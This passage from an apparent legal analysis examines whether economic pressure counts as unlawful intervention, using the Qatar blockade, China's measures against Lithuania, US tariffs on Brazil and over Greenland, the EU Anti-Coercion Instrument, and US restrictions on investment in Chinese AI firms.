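Under the rights approach, pressure is coercive if it breaks, or threatens to break, an obligation owed to the target or its nationals. This adds to existing law because it also covers threats. Threatening to break a trade treaty is not generally unlawful, but under this approach it would be if a state used the threat to dictate its neighbour's foreign policy. The approach is fairly predictable, since governments already know most of their obligations. But it would not protect a poor country from a rich one that had promised it nothing.

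Helal takes a similar position. He defines intervention as using unlawful means to pursue an unlawful end, namely a concession within the reserved domain. If a state uses only lawful means, he calls it persuasion. Lawful acts count as intervention only when they are part of a campaign that also includes unlawful acts, and the whole campaign is then a single "composite breach". Withholding a benefit that a state owes is also an unlawful means. If the United States refused to honour its treaty duty to defend Japan until Japan raised its defence budget, Helal would call that coercion.

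He criticises the International Court of Justice for judging the American measures against Nicaragua one by one in 1986. In his view, it should have asked whether the embargo, the military manoeuvres and the support for the contras belonged to a common strategy. On that approach, the embargo would have been part of an unlawful intervention even if it was lawful on its own. The measures against Qatar would also be intervention if at least one of them, such as the closure of airspace or the expulsions, broke an obligation.

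It is sensible to treat a co-ordinated campaign as a composite breach, but Helal's rule gives odd results in some cases. A country that cut off all trade with a dependent neighbour to change its form of government would merely be persuading it, as long as it broke no other rule. If it also detained one of the neighbour's diplomats for the same purpose, the entire embargo would become part of an intervention. It is hard to see why detaining one diplomat should change the legal status of the whole embargo.

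### How much harm is severe

The severity approach avoids that result because it measures pressure by the damage it does or threatens, whether or not it breaks another rule. Milanovic favours this approach, with a threshold high enough to exclude ordinary hard bargaining. In a 2009 article on non-intervention, Maziar Jamnejad and Michael Wood also thought that acts were likely to be coercive only if they reached a certain magnitude and the state meant them to force a change of policy. Neither Milanovic nor the 2009 article gives a figure for the threshold. The threshold requiring harm comparable to force is a stricter version of the same idea.

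The two approaches can give different results. For years Greece blocked Macedonia's entry into NATO because it objected to the country's name, which is plainly for the country itself to choose. The International Court of Justice held in 2011 that Greece had broken a 1995 agreement by objecting to Macedonia's membership. That breach would satisfy the rights approach, but Milanovic is unsure whether the harm to Macedonia was severe enough to count under the other approach.

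Measuring severity requires looking at how much the target depends on the state applying the pressure, since, as Milanovic notes, a threat that is severe for San Marino might not be for the United States. It also matters how broad the measures are and whether the target can find what it needs elsewhere. Qatar's geography made it highly dependent on its neighbours, and the measures were very broad, covering trade, transport, post, diplomacy and the movement of people. But Qatar had alternatives, as it opened new trade routes and had enough money to pay for them.

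Helal ranks economic measures by how coercive they are. A total embargo ranks highest and the withdrawal of aid lowest, with embargoes on particular goods, asset freezes and financial sanctions, and blocked loans from international lenders in between. He does not use the ranking to decide what is lawful, and it would be a poor guide, because losing aid that pays for 40 per cent of a state's budget is far worse for that state than a total embargo by a country it barely trades with.

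The availability of alternatives is the most troublesome of these measures. Caroline Krass, as general counsel of the US Defense Department, objected to requiring coercion to succeed because the same act could then be intervention against one state and not against another, "depending only on attributes of the target State". Milanovic quotes this with approval, yet his severity test also depends on the target's attributes. Qatar's wealth helped it to resist, and he says this resistance should not count against Qatar. But the same wealth made Qatar less vulnerable, which he says a court should consider.

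A partial solution is to judge severity by what the coercing state could foresee when it acted. In June 2017 the four states knew that they were closing the routes for most of a desert country's food, and could not be sure how quickly it would find others. This test would take account of Qatar's known reserves but not its later success. On this basis the blockade was probably severe enough in its first weeks, and the case for calling it unlawful intervention is stronger than Nicaragua's case against the American embargo. The case is much weaker under the control test, because Qatar kept its alliances, its broadcaster and its foreign policy throughout.

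### Two rulings that never reached intervention

The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states have agreed to let it. In 1986 it could apply customary law to Nicaragua's claims because the United States had accepted its jurisdiction in general terms. Qatar had no such basis for suing the four states over intervention. Like Iran, it had to rely on treaties that each covered only part of the dispute.

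Qatar brought one challenge under aviation law. It complained to the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel, that the airspace closures broke two treaties from 1944. The four states replied that the real dispute was about terrorism and the Riyadh agreements. They said they had closed their airspace as a countermeasure, and that an aviation body had no authority to judge that defence. When the Council decided it could hear the complaints, they appealed to the International Court of Justice.

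On 14 July 2020 the Court rejected the appeals. It held that a disagreement about aviation treaties remains one even when it arises in a wider political dispute. It also held that a state cannot remove a case from the Council's jurisdiction by pleading countermeasures, because otherwise any state could escape that jurisdiction by raising the defence. The Court did not decide whether the countermeasures were valid or the airspace closure lawful, and the political dispute ended before the Council had ruled on either point.

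The other route was the 1965 convention against racial discrimination. Qatar sued only the Emirates, because Saudi Arabia, Bahrain and Egypt had rejected the Court's jurisdiction when they joined that treaty. Qatar argued that expelling Qataris was discrimination based on "national origin". In July 2018 the Court ordered the Emirates, by eight votes to seven, to let divided families reunite and to let Qatari students finish their courses or collect their records while the case continued.

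On 4 February 2021, a month after the settlement at Al-Ula, the Court held by eleven votes to six that it had no jurisdiction. It reasoned that national origin is fixed at birth, whereas nationality is a legal status that can change. The Emirates had expelled people for being Qatari citizens, and the convention does not forbid states to treat foreigners differently based on their current citizenship.

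## Trade pressure tied to political demands, and the European Union's anti-coercion law

Western governments long resisted a broad legal ban on economic pressure, and most still vote against UN resolutions condemning unilateral sanctions. Since 2021, China and the United States have both used trade to press political demands on European states, much as Qatar's neighbours did to Qatar in 2017. The European Union now has a law against "economic coercion", and according to its preamble, the worst cases already break international law.

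### China's trade cut-off of Lithuania

In November 2021 Taiwan opened a representative office in Vilnius, Lithuania's capital. Many countries that do not recognise Taiwan host such an office, usually named after Taiwan's capital, Taipei, but Lithuania allowed this one to use "Taiwanese" instead. China, which regards Taiwan as its own territory, saw the name as a step towards recognising a separate state. It had already recalled its ambassador in August, and it now downgraded diplomatic relations, both ordinary acts of retorsion.

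The trade measures were harder to defend. In early December, Lithuanian exporters found they could no longer clear goods through Chinese customs, whose computer system had stopped listing Lithuania as a country of origin. Over the first ten months of 2022, Lithuanian exports to China were 80 per cent lower than a year earlier. But China had bought only about 1 per cent of Lithuania's exports, so the direct loss was small.

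The pressure on companies elsewhere in Europe was potentially much more serious. Chinese authorities also threatened European multinationals during the dispute, according to *The Anti-Coercion Instrument*, a master's thesis from Lund University (Peters and Abrahamsson, 2026). *Tough trade*, a paper from the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), warned that China was now interfering with the EU's own market. Refusing to buy Lithuanian goods withholds China's own trade, whereas making a German manufacturer choose between its Lithuanian suppliers and its Chinese customers deprives those suppliers of a willing buyer in a third country.

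China never published a list of demands. Its foreign ministry called on Lithuania to correct its mistake and denied that there was an embargo. A court would therefore have had to infer both the embargo and the demand, though the timing made both inferences fairly easy.

Whether Lithuania was free to choose the name is less clear. When the two countries established relations in 1991, Lithuania undertook not to have official relations with Taiwan. China argued that the office broke this undertaking and interfered in China's internal affairs. Lithuania replied that the office had no diplomatic status. If the undertaking was binding and covered the office, the name lay outside Lithuania's reserved domain. Neither point is certain, since a diplomatic communiqué may be only a political text, and an office's name does not by itself create official relations.

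The European Union took the dispute to the World Trade Organization in January 2022 and requested a panel that December. It complained of discrimination and import restrictions, but not of intervention, which the WTO cannot judge. The EU suspended the case in January 2024, and the panel's authority lapsed a year later without a ruling.

### A tariff over a criminal trial in Brazil

In 1945 Brazil had wanted the UN Charter to ban economic force, so its past position was easier to reconcile with opposing trade pressure than the Europeans' was. On 9 July 2025 President Trump published a letter to Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, announcing a 50 per cent tariff on all Brazilian goods from 1 August. Brazil was then trying its former president, Jair Bolsonaro, for plotting a coup after he lost the 2022 election. Trump called the trial a witch hunt that "should end IMMEDIATELY".

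Besides the trial, Trump objected to Brazilian court orders against American social media companies and to what he called an American trade deficit with Brazil, although the United States sold Brazil more goods than it bought. He offered to consider adjusting the tariff if Brazil opened its markets, but made no such offer about the trial. A lawyer for the United States could therefore describe the letter as aggressive trade bargaining that also included a complaint about Bolsonaro.

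That defence weakened on 30 July, when Trump signed the order imposing the tariff. He gave the alleged persecution of Bolsonaro as one reason for declaring a national emergency, and reserved the power to change the tariff if Brazil aligned sufficiently with the United States on the matters in the order. Washington had already revoked the visa of Alexandre de Moraes, the judge overseeing the case, and on 30 July it also froze any assets he had in the United States. Refusing a visa is a standard example of retorsion, but here it was part of a campaign to influence the outcome of a trial.

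Lula replied within hours that Brazil was a sovereign country that would not accept tutelage, and that only its courts could decide the case. In August, Brazil requested consultations at the WTO, arguing that the tariff exceeded the ceilings the United States had promised and discriminated against Brazilian goods. The United States agreed to talk but said the issues concerned national security, which the WTO could not review.

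A state's prosecution of its own former president for crimes against the state falls within its reserved domain. But Brazil has treaty duties to give defendants a fair trial, so pressure to correct a real unfairness would not interfere with a choice Brazil is free to make. Trump demanded that Brazil end the trial, which its fair-trial duties did not require.

The harm was considerable but uneven. The United States bought about 12 per cent of Brazil's exports in 2024, and the order exempted aircraft, orange juice, oil and other goods that made up roughly 45 per cent of those sales. Brazil's Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro in September and sentenced him to more than 27 years in prison. Trump nevertheless lifted the extra duty on coffee, beef and some other foods in November. The US Supreme Court's ruling of February 2026, which ended the threatened tariff on Cuba's oil suppliers, removed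 the legal basis for the remaining duties.

### The tariff threat over Greenland

On 17 January 2026 Trump announced a tariff on Denmark, Norway, Sweden, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Finland and the United Kingdom. The rate would be 10 per cent from 1 February and 25 per cent from 1 June. The tariff would stay in place until a deal was reached for the "Complete and Total purchase of Greenland" (Axios, *Trump announces tariffs on 8 NATO allies*, 2026). Greenland is a self-governing part of the Kingdom of Denmark.

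This is the clearest demand of the three, and it concerns territory, which is about as far inside the reserved domain as a subject can be. Yet seven of the eight states could not have sold Greenland. Associated Press' *Trump says 8 EU countries to be charged 10% tariff* (2026) gives their opposition to American control of the island as the reason for the tariff. The tariff therefore pressured states such as France and Norway over their foreign policy, and each would have had a claim separate from Denmark's.

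The eight governments replied the next day in a joint text, the Norwegian government's *Statement by Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden* (2026). They invoked sovereignty and territorial integrity, but they objected to the tariff threats on the ground that such threats "undermine transatlantic relations", and did not call them unlawful. António Costa, who chairs the meetings of EU leaders, came closer to a legal objection in *Statement by President Costa on Greenland*. He reported that member states considered the tariffs incompatible with the EU-US trade agreement and were ready to defend themselves against "any form of coercion".

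According to Agence Europe's *EU27 will attempt to develop a joint response*, Costa also said that Europe could not accept violations of international law in Greenland. It is unclear which violation he meant. The American administration had until then refused to rule out military action, and a threat of force would breach the UN Charter whether or not the tariffs were lawful.

DW reports that at Davos, the day before an emergency summit of EU leaders, Trump suspended the tariff threat and said he would not use force. The threat had lasted four days, and no importer had paid any of the tariffs. If a threat alone can be coercive, as Milanovic argues, withdrawing it does not change that, but this one was so short that it is hard to say how much pressure Denmark was under.

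None of the three episodes meets the control test, because Lithuania kept the office's name while the WTO case ran, Brazil finished its trial and Denmark kept Greenland. All three come much closer to meeting the demand test. The target in each case could also argue that the measure broke a WTO commitment. If that argument succeeded and no security exception applied, the breach would be enough to make the measure coercive under the rights approach.

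### How the regulation defines economic coercion

The European Union's Anti-Coercion Instrument, *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675*, entered into force on 27 December 2023. *The EU’s Anti Coercion Instrument*, from the German Marshall Fund think tank, traces the idea to the first Trump administration, which imposed tariffs on European steel and threatened sanctions over a Russian gas pipeline. China's treatment of Lithuania was the immediate catalyst.

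Under Article 2, a non-EU country engages in economic coercion when it applies or threatens a measure affecting trade or investment to make the Union or a member state adopt, change, stop or refrain from a particular act. The measure must thereby interfere in their "legitimate sovereign choices". An omission can count as a measure. The article writes the demand test into legislation and covers a very broad range of demands, since the "particular act" can be as slight as an official body expressing a position.

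The EU must then take five factors into account:

- how intense, severe, frequent, long and broad the measure is, and how much pressure it creates;
- whether the country has a pattern of such interference, including against others;
- how far the measure encroaches on an area of sovereignty;
- whether the country is acting on a legitimate concern that is internationally recognised;
- whether it first made serious attempts, in good faith, to settle the matter by negotiation or adjudication.

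The preamble to the European Union's anti-coercion law lists peace and security, human rights, the environment and climate change as examples of legitimate concerns. The non-intervention rule has no such exception. The legitimate-concerns factor is convenient for the European Union, which imposes sanctions over human rights and Russia's war in Ukraine and would not want them to count as coercion under its own definition.

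The procedure is slow by design:

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Examine the foreign measure | European Commission | Normally up to 4 months |
| Decide whether it is economic coercion | Council of member governments, by qualified majority | 8 weeks, normally 10 at most |
| Ask the country to stop, hold talks and assess whether to respond | Commission | Normally up to 6 months |
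| Adopt response measures | Commission, with the backing of a committee of member states | No fixed limit |
| Apply them | Member states and the Commission | Normally within 3 months of adoption |

The responses can include tariffs, import and export restrictions, and limits on services, investment and public contracts. If every step took the maximum time normally allowed, the responses would start about 15 months after the examination began. The Commission can move faster, and it can skip the final warning if giving it would defeat the purpose. But if the coercion is still just a threat, the response takes effect only when the other country carries it out.

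### A law that nobody has used

By early December 2026 the European Union had never used the instrument. Some governments considered it during the tariff dispute with the United States in July 2025, and President Macron of France called for its use in response to Trump's threat over Greenland. EU leaders took no decision at the January summit, since Trump had just withdrawn the threat.

*Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, a November 2026 paper from the Global Trade Policy Observatory (GTPO), blames the voting rule. Even recognising that coercion has occurred takes a qualified majority, which requires at least 15 of the 27 member states. GTPO counted 27 publicly documented episodes against EU members since 2016. The broadest episode directly hit or particularly exposed seven states, and 12 members do not appear in the data. A finding of coercion therefore needs votes from governments that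 have lost nothing and might face retaliation for it. GTPO proposes letting the Commission make the finding and leaving governments in control of the response.

In October 2026 France and Germany called for a stronger response to distorted trade, and German officials wanted a tool as powerful as Section 301, the American law that lets Washington investigate and punish foreign practices it considers unfair. Trump had ordered a Section 301 investigation of Brazil in the same letter in which he attacked the Bolsonaro trial. In *Expert warns EU ‘301-style’ tool will backfire*, an article in the Chinese state-run *Global Times*, Liu (2026) pointed out that Europe had challenged Section 301 at the WTO in 1998.

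The trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, has promised to present a new instrument on 9 December that would restrict access to the EU market when the Union's interests require it. The Commission is expected to be able to act before it finishes an investigation, according to the Danish newspaper B.T. (*EU-Kommission er snart klar med nyt handelsinstrument over for Kina*, 2026). Zurstrassen and Schaupp (*Europe needs new trade tools*, 2026) think that new tools could help with dependence and overcapacity, but that Europe already has the tool it needs against coercion and lacks agreement to use it.

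The EU would be making no demand if it restricted Chinese goods only to protect its factories. But if it offered to lift the restrictions once China changed its industrial policy, China could argue that this was coercion under the EU's own definition. The EU could reply that WTO rules already limit some Chinese subsidies, but that would cover only part of the policy.

### Whether the regulation calls economic coercion illegal

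The preamble repeats the 1970 Declaration's ban on using economic measures to coerce a state and asserts that the ban reflects customary international law. It says that trade or investment restrictions breach that law when the restricting country wants the target to do something that falls within the target's sovereignty and that it has no legal duty to do, and when the coercion reaches "a certain qualitative or quantitative threshold". That threshold depends on both the objectives and the means.

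Under Article 8, the European Union may break its own international obligations in response to economic coercion only "insofar as" the foreign measure is an internationally wrongful act. Otherwise it must respond within those obligations, which often means retorsion. A finding of economic coercion under Article 2 does not establish that the measure is unlawful. To take a countermeasure, the EU would have to show separately that the measure broke the ban on intervention or another rule of international law.

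In a Danish master's thesis, *Hvor langt kan EU gå i kampen mod økonomisk tvang fra tredjelande?*, Egsmose (2025) argues that the regulation's concept of economic coercion probably falls below the threshold for unlawful intervention. This seems right about Article 2 taken alone, which lists severity as a factor but sets no minimum. A modest tariff aimed at a parliamentary resolution could satisfy its wording. The preamble is worded more carefully, and to that extent the regulation's drafters agree with Egsmose that economic coercion can fall short of unlawful intervention. They disagree about how often real cases would reach that threshold, which nobody can calculate while the threshold has no figure.

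If the threshold depends on objectives as well as means, a demand for territory might meet it with less economic harm than a demand about an office's name. That would help Denmark, which was threatened with limited losses but had territory at stake. This reading is plausible, but it rests on one sentence in a preamble, and no court has adopted it.

Even if economic coercion is unlawful, a European countermeasure against it may be unlawful too. In *'To deter and counteract economic coercion'*, Jackson and Paddeu (2025) leave aside whether economic coercion breaches international law and ask who may respond if it does. Suppose China unlawfully coerces Lithuania, and the EU responds with a tariff above its WTO ceilings. German customs officers would have to collect the tariff, which would breach Germany's own obligations to China, even though China coerced only Lithuania. According to the preamble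 of the EU's anti-coercion law, coercing one member affects the whole Union. Jackson and Paddeu reply that an economic effect on the Union is not the same as a legal injury. They examine four possible justifications, including acting on the injured state's behalf, and find none entirely convincing.

Egsmose adds that the regulation relies on rules written for states, not for international organisations, and that WTO law generally requires members to take trade disputes to the WTO before retaliating. These objections do not apply to responses that break no obligation, but they weaken the legal basis for responses that would otherwise break one, which are what the instrument adds to the EU's existing options.

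### How far this moves custom

The regulation is better evidence of *opinio juris* than most statements about coercion, because it is binding legislation and states a view of the law. The member states have given the Union exclusive power over trade policy, so it is reasonable to look for their position in its legislation. Some of the states that resisted broad bans in the 1970s now belong to a Union that takes the view that trade restrictions can breach customary law. This is hard to reconcile with the view that only force and support for rebels can be coercive.

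Other Western statements are much weaker. In June 2023 the United States, which sent the letter to Brazil two years later, joined the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Japan in a declaration against "trade-related economic coercion". They objected to trade measures that are abusive, arbitrary or pretextual and that put pressure on another government's choices. Those adjectives leave room for the signatories' own sanctions, and the declaration mostly presents coercion as a danger to the trading system.

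State conduct in the three disputes adds little to the case for a prohibition. The targets mostly relied on trade law or spoke of sovereignty in general terms, much as European governments did over the Soviet pipeline. China's denial of an embargo helps the case somewhat, since a government that hides a measure is not claiming a right to it. The United States' conduct counts against a prohibition, because it acted openly and claimed that the WTO could not review its security reasons. The EU has never made a formal finding of economic coercion, so the political reluctance that GTPO describes has kept it from creating practice that could develop its own legal claim.

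This record supports the existing non-intervention rule and makes it harder for European governments to argue that economic pressure can never breach it. It does not establish a new ban or settle how much pressure breaches the rule. The European definition is narrower than the control test in one respect, because it requires an attempt to obtain or prevent a particular act. A technology embargo like CoCom's, which was not tied to a demand, would probably fall outside the definition.

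## The United States ban on investment in Chinese AI companies

The United States restricts American investment in Chinese AI companies to slow a rival's military technology, much as CoCom's members refused to sell computers to the Soviet bloc for the same purpose. Neither the United States nor CoCom's members named a concession that would end the restrictions. The American programme withholds money, and the advice and contacts that investors bring, rather than machines. In October 2026 the US Treasury proposed extending the programme to almost every Chinese company that develops AI.

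### From two tiers to a flat ban

President Biden began the programme with an executive order on 9 August 2023. It covered China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and three technologies: semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), the text of the new proposal, notes that the order also addressed "intangible benefits" that help companies succeed. For example, a venture capital firm might find a start-up its first customers or recruit its managers.

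The Treasury's rules took effect on 2 January 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* describes a two-tier system in which the Treasury bans the investments that pose the most acute risks and requires investors to report others. The Treasury does not review deals case by case, so investors must work out for themselves whether a deal is legal. In the first 21 months, investors reported about 100 investments in chips and AI.

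On 18 December 2025 Congress put the programme into statute with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act. The Act added supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the list of technologies, and Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia to the list of countries. It expires after seven years.

The Treasury published its proposal for carrying out the Act on 22 October 2026. The draft uses "super intelligence systems" to mean AI systems, not machines cleverer than people. *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals* (Stan, 2026) traces the term to an order of 29 September in which President Trump renamed AI "super intelligence".

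Under the 2025 rules, the treatment of an AI company depends on what its systems are for and how many arithmetic operations it used to train them. The proposal would drop both criteria and ban investment in covered companies that develop any AI system, according to *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale.

| What the Chinese company develops | Rules since January 2025 | Proposal of October 2026 |
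|---|---|---|
| AI intended for military, government intelligence or mass surveillance use | Ban | Ban |
| AI trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or 10²⁴ if mainly on biological sequence data | Ban | Ban |
| Other AI trained with more than 10²³ operations | Report | Ban |
| Other AI intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics or controlling robots | Report | Ban |
| Any other AI | No restriction | Ban |

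*Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), an analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, explains that AI is advancing too fast for a single computing threshold to identify the advanced models. It interprets the new definition as covering anything that runs on an AI model, including industrial robots, self-driving cars and drones.

The public can comment on the proposal until 7 December 2026, and the Treasury must issue a final rule by 13 March 2027. Until then the 2025 rules apply. The new rules would not be retroactive, as the law firm Wiley points out in *Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026).

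### Exceptions and foreign subsidiaries

The proposal exempts many purchases of publicly traded shares and some investments through funds. Reports differ on small deals. ABC News' *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026) describes the whole rule as applying only above $50,000. Radar Digital's *US broadens proposal for a veto on AI investments in China* (2026) reports that the $50,000 limit removes only the duty to report, and that a banned investment stays banned whatever its size. If that is right, the limit would help few investors in Chinese AI, because hardly any AI deals would be subject only to reporting.

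The president can also exempt an activity in the national interest, according to the text of the Act in PolicyRisk's *Prohibition on Investments*. But another part of the Act lets the president stop Americans from buying significant amounts of shares or debt in Chinese companies with large defence or surveillance businesses.

The programme also reaches companies outside the United States. Under the 2025 rules, an American company must take reasonable steps to stop a foreign company it controls from making a banned investment. The COINS Act lets the Treasury impose the ban directly on these "controlled foreign entities". Americans who work for other foreign companies may not direct deals that would be illegal for an American investor. Under the proposal, they would also have to report lower-tier deals.

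In July 2026 the Treasury enforced these duties by fining an American company $200,000 for not reporting a subsidiary's $92,500 investment in a Chinese AI and robotics company.

### What the United States says the ban is for

Purpose matters under both tests of coercion. In a press release reprinted in *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the rules are meant to "prevent our adversaries from using U.S. investment to develop critical technologies" that threaten American security. In the proposal, the US Treasury also cites Congress's concern that American money benefits an adversary's "military modernization efforts, surveillance states, and human rights abuses".

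Both passages are about what American money funds. Neither contains a demand that China change a policy, and China could develop the same technologies with other money without defying anything in them.

Some members of Congress want to keep American money from strengthening China's economy as well as its military. The research firm Kharon quotes John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complaining that Americans' savings had helped "build up China's military and economy". One legislator's remark is weak evidence of what a state intends, but a ban on every AI system fits that aim better than the old criteria did, because it would stop an American from funding a Chinese robot that picks tomatoes. The Treasury's best answer is that the same software might later guide a drone, and that nobody can reliably predict which civilian systems will have military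 uses.

### Whether any treaty obliges capital to leave

If the United States had no duty to let its citizens invest in China and the ban were not coercive, it would need no further defence. No general rule of customary law requires a government to let money leave the country. Many governments restricted capital outflows for much of the twentieth century, and China still limits how much foreign currency its citizens may buy each year. The founding treaty of the International Monetary Fund, to which both countries belong, allows members to control capital movements if they do not restrict payments for current transactions such as ordinary trade.

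China has no friendship treaty with the United States like the one that decided Nicaragua's case. The two governments began negotiating an investment treaty in 2008 but never concluded one. Even a standard investment treaty would probably not have helped China, because such treaties protect foreigners' investments in the host country and seldom oblige an investor's own government to let it invest abroad.

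China has a slightly better argument under World Trade Organization rules. A member that promises to let foreigners supply a service across its border must also allow any movement of capital that is an essential part of the service. But American promises of this kind mainly cover foreign suppliers' access to customers in the United States, and buying a stake in a Beijing start-up is an investment, not the purchase of a service. The United States would also invoke the WTO's security exceptions. The OECD's binding code on capital movements does cover outward investment, but China is not an OECD member, and the code also has a security exception.

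China's case would therefore have to rest largely on the non-intervention rule.

### Whether building an AI industry is a free choice

China is free to decide whether to build an AI industry, since the reserved domain includes a state's choice of economic system. It is also free to modernise its army, however much that worries the United States, unless it has accepted a limit on its forces.

The reference to human rights abuses is different, because China has no right to commit them. It has joined conventions including those against torture and racial discrimination. If the United States banned investment only in companies whose systems helped to persecute a minority, it could use Milanovic's argument that pressure to obey the law does not intrude on a free choice. That argument partly supports the old criterion on mass surveillance, but not a ban on investment in all AI development, because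 most AI breaks no legal duty.

### Refusing capital without making a demand

The investment ban currently fails the demand test because it makes no demand that China could comply with. The COINS Act has an expiry date but no list of reforms like the one Congress wrote for Cuba.

That could change if Washington started to bargain with the ban. Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed a trade truce in 2025, and in September 2026 they extended it into January. If the United States offered exemptions in return for more Chinese exports of rare earths, the metals needed for magnets and electronics, it would be making a demand. China would still have to show that losing American investment was severe enough to count as coercion rather than hard bargaining. Rhodium Group sees the proposed ban as a sign of limits to what Trump will trade away, which makes such an offer less likely for now.

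Under the control test, the main difficulty for China is that the ban withholds new American investment without taking away anything Chinese companies already have. A start-up that can't raise money from an American fund is in the same position as if the fund had never been interested. Because the new rules would not be retroactive, Chinese companies could keep the American money they already have, and they could seek new investment elsewhere. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found in 2023 that American investors had taken part in about 17 per cent of investment deals in Chinese AI companies between 2015 and 2021, which is a substantial share but leaves most deals without American investors.

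The 2023 order was partly aimed at the contacts and expertise that come with American investment, which are harder to replace than cash. Losing them may make China's AI industry less successful, but the Chinese government can still subsidise, regulate and direct it. New Zealand's definition of coercion protects "inherently sovereign functions", which include China's AI policy but not a start-up's ability to hire a good sales director.

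The ban is harder to defend when it reaches foreign companies. A German subsidiary of an American company may want to invest money it earned in Germany, which the United States never had a right to withhold. If American law stops the deal, China loses a willing investor that German law allowed to invest. The pipeline rules of June 1982 also covered foreign subsidiaries, and even the American government's lawyers doubted that reach. But those rules also bound foreign companies that merely held an American licence, while the investment rules apply only where an American controls the company or directs the deal. Germany would have a simpler complaint than China, since it could object to the American claim of jurisdiction without proving coercion.

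Investors with no American owners or managers may still replace the lost money. Rhodium Group expects Washington to press its trading partners to adopt similar rules, partly because American companies will complain that their foreign rivals can still buy into Chinese firms. If those governments agreed freely, they would be jointly withholding investment, as in CoCom's later decades. If they agreed because of a tariff threat, the United States would be depriving China of other countries' capital, and the partners might have their own intervention claims.

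### Sanctions over stolen trade secrets

On 19 October 2026, three days before the Treasury's proposal, the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities over the theft of trade secrets from Google. Unlike the investment ban, the sanctions apply to named entities and block any property those entities have in the United States. The United States also claims that the sanctions are a response to wrongdoing.

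ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) recounts the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer who founded Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. According to the State Department, Ding claimed that the company could reproduce Google's AI infrastructure. MiraclePlus, a start-up programme, gave Zhisuan seed money for a stake, and the other three sanctioned entities have links to MiraclePlus. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. A judge later dismissed the espionage charges and sentenced him to 12 months in prison, and the Justice Department is appealing against the dismissal.

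Blocking property looks less like retorsion than refusing to invest, because it deprives the owner of something it already has. But the theft does not make the sanctions a countermeasure. A countermeasure must respond to a breach by a state, and the State Department found that Zhisuan "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" significant theft. China would be responsible for a private company's theft only in limited circumstances, such as when the company acted on its instructions or under its control. The espionage charges required proof that Ding meant to benefit a foreign government or its agents, or knew that he would. Even if prosecutors win their appeal, that would not establish that he acted on a government's orders.

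The United States must therefore defend the sanctions mainly by citing its authority over property on its own territory. A freeze leaves the owner with title, so it is not a taking, though a freeze that lasts for many years may come to look like one. A treaty could have given the companies firmer protection, but China has none with the United States comparable to the 1955 treaty between the United States and Iran. In 2023 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had broken that treaty by letting people with court judgments against the Iranian state collect from Iranian companies' assets.

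The sanctions are harder to challenge as prohibited intervention than the investment ban is. They target five entities over alleged theft and do not pressure the Chinese government to give up AI or anything else. They probably have very little effect on the industry as a whole, whereas the investment ban would apply to companies that nobody has accused of theft.

### China's objections and the Manus case

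On 20 October, China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and denied that stolen secrets had contributed to the country's progress in AI. The next day it condemned an American order for civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. Li (2026) reports in *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* that the ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and called for an end to its discriminatory measures.

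These are mostly arguments from trade law, which restricts discrimination and allows exceptions for security. Neither statement invoked the non-intervention rule, and both came before the Treasury published its proposal. In August 2023 China's foreign ministry had come closer to claiming intervention when it described Biden's order as economic coercion intended to deprive China of its right to develop. But the ministry did not identify any demand that the United States was making of China, and the UN General Assembly's 1986 declaration on the right to development is not binding.

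China also decides for itself which foreigners may own its AI companies. Under rules in force since January 2021, Chinese authorities can review foreign investments that affect national security, including purchases that give a foreigner control of a company with key technology. They can block a deal or order the parties to undo it.

Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders that makes AI agents, faced controls from both countries. In 2025 the Treasury examined an investment in it by the American venture capital firm Benchmark. According to Rhodium Group, the Treasury struggled to justify the review after Manus moved its legal home to Singapore. The October proposal would make such a review easier, because the review would depend on where a company does most of its business and whether anyone in China can direct its management.

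In December 2025 the American company Meta announced that it was buying Manus. China's commerce ministry opened a review the following month, and in April 2026 Chinese authorities prohibited the purchase and told the parties to reverse it. China was refusing to give up technology it regarded as its own and made no demand of the United States, so few lawyers would call the decision intervention.

This makes it harder for China to argue that customary law requires open investment in AI. Both governments claim a right to stop such deals for security reasons and openly act on that claim. Such practice and belief would support the lawfulness of these controls. A Chinese lawyer could still distinguish the two policies, since China was controlling the sale of one company and the United States wants to cut off a whole industry. But that distinction rests on the amount of harm, which the law has no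 agreed way to measure.

Both governments also treated a company based in Singapore as Chinese. Singapore could have objected to Washington or Beijing much as the European Community did over the pipeline rules, though its case would have been weaker if the company still did most of its work in China.

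## Limits on where AI researchers may study and work

The United States and China restrict people as well as investment, because researchers can carry know-how abroad without selling a company. The United States refuses visas to some Chinese researchers and forbids Americans to help China make advanced chips. China restricts foreign travel by its own AI experts, and while it investigated Meta's purchase of the start-up Manus, it barred two of the company's co-founders from leaving the country. China's travel limits are harder to defend than American visa refusals, because human rights law gives everyone a right to leave a country, but foreigners have no general right to enter one.

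### Keeping Chinese researchers out

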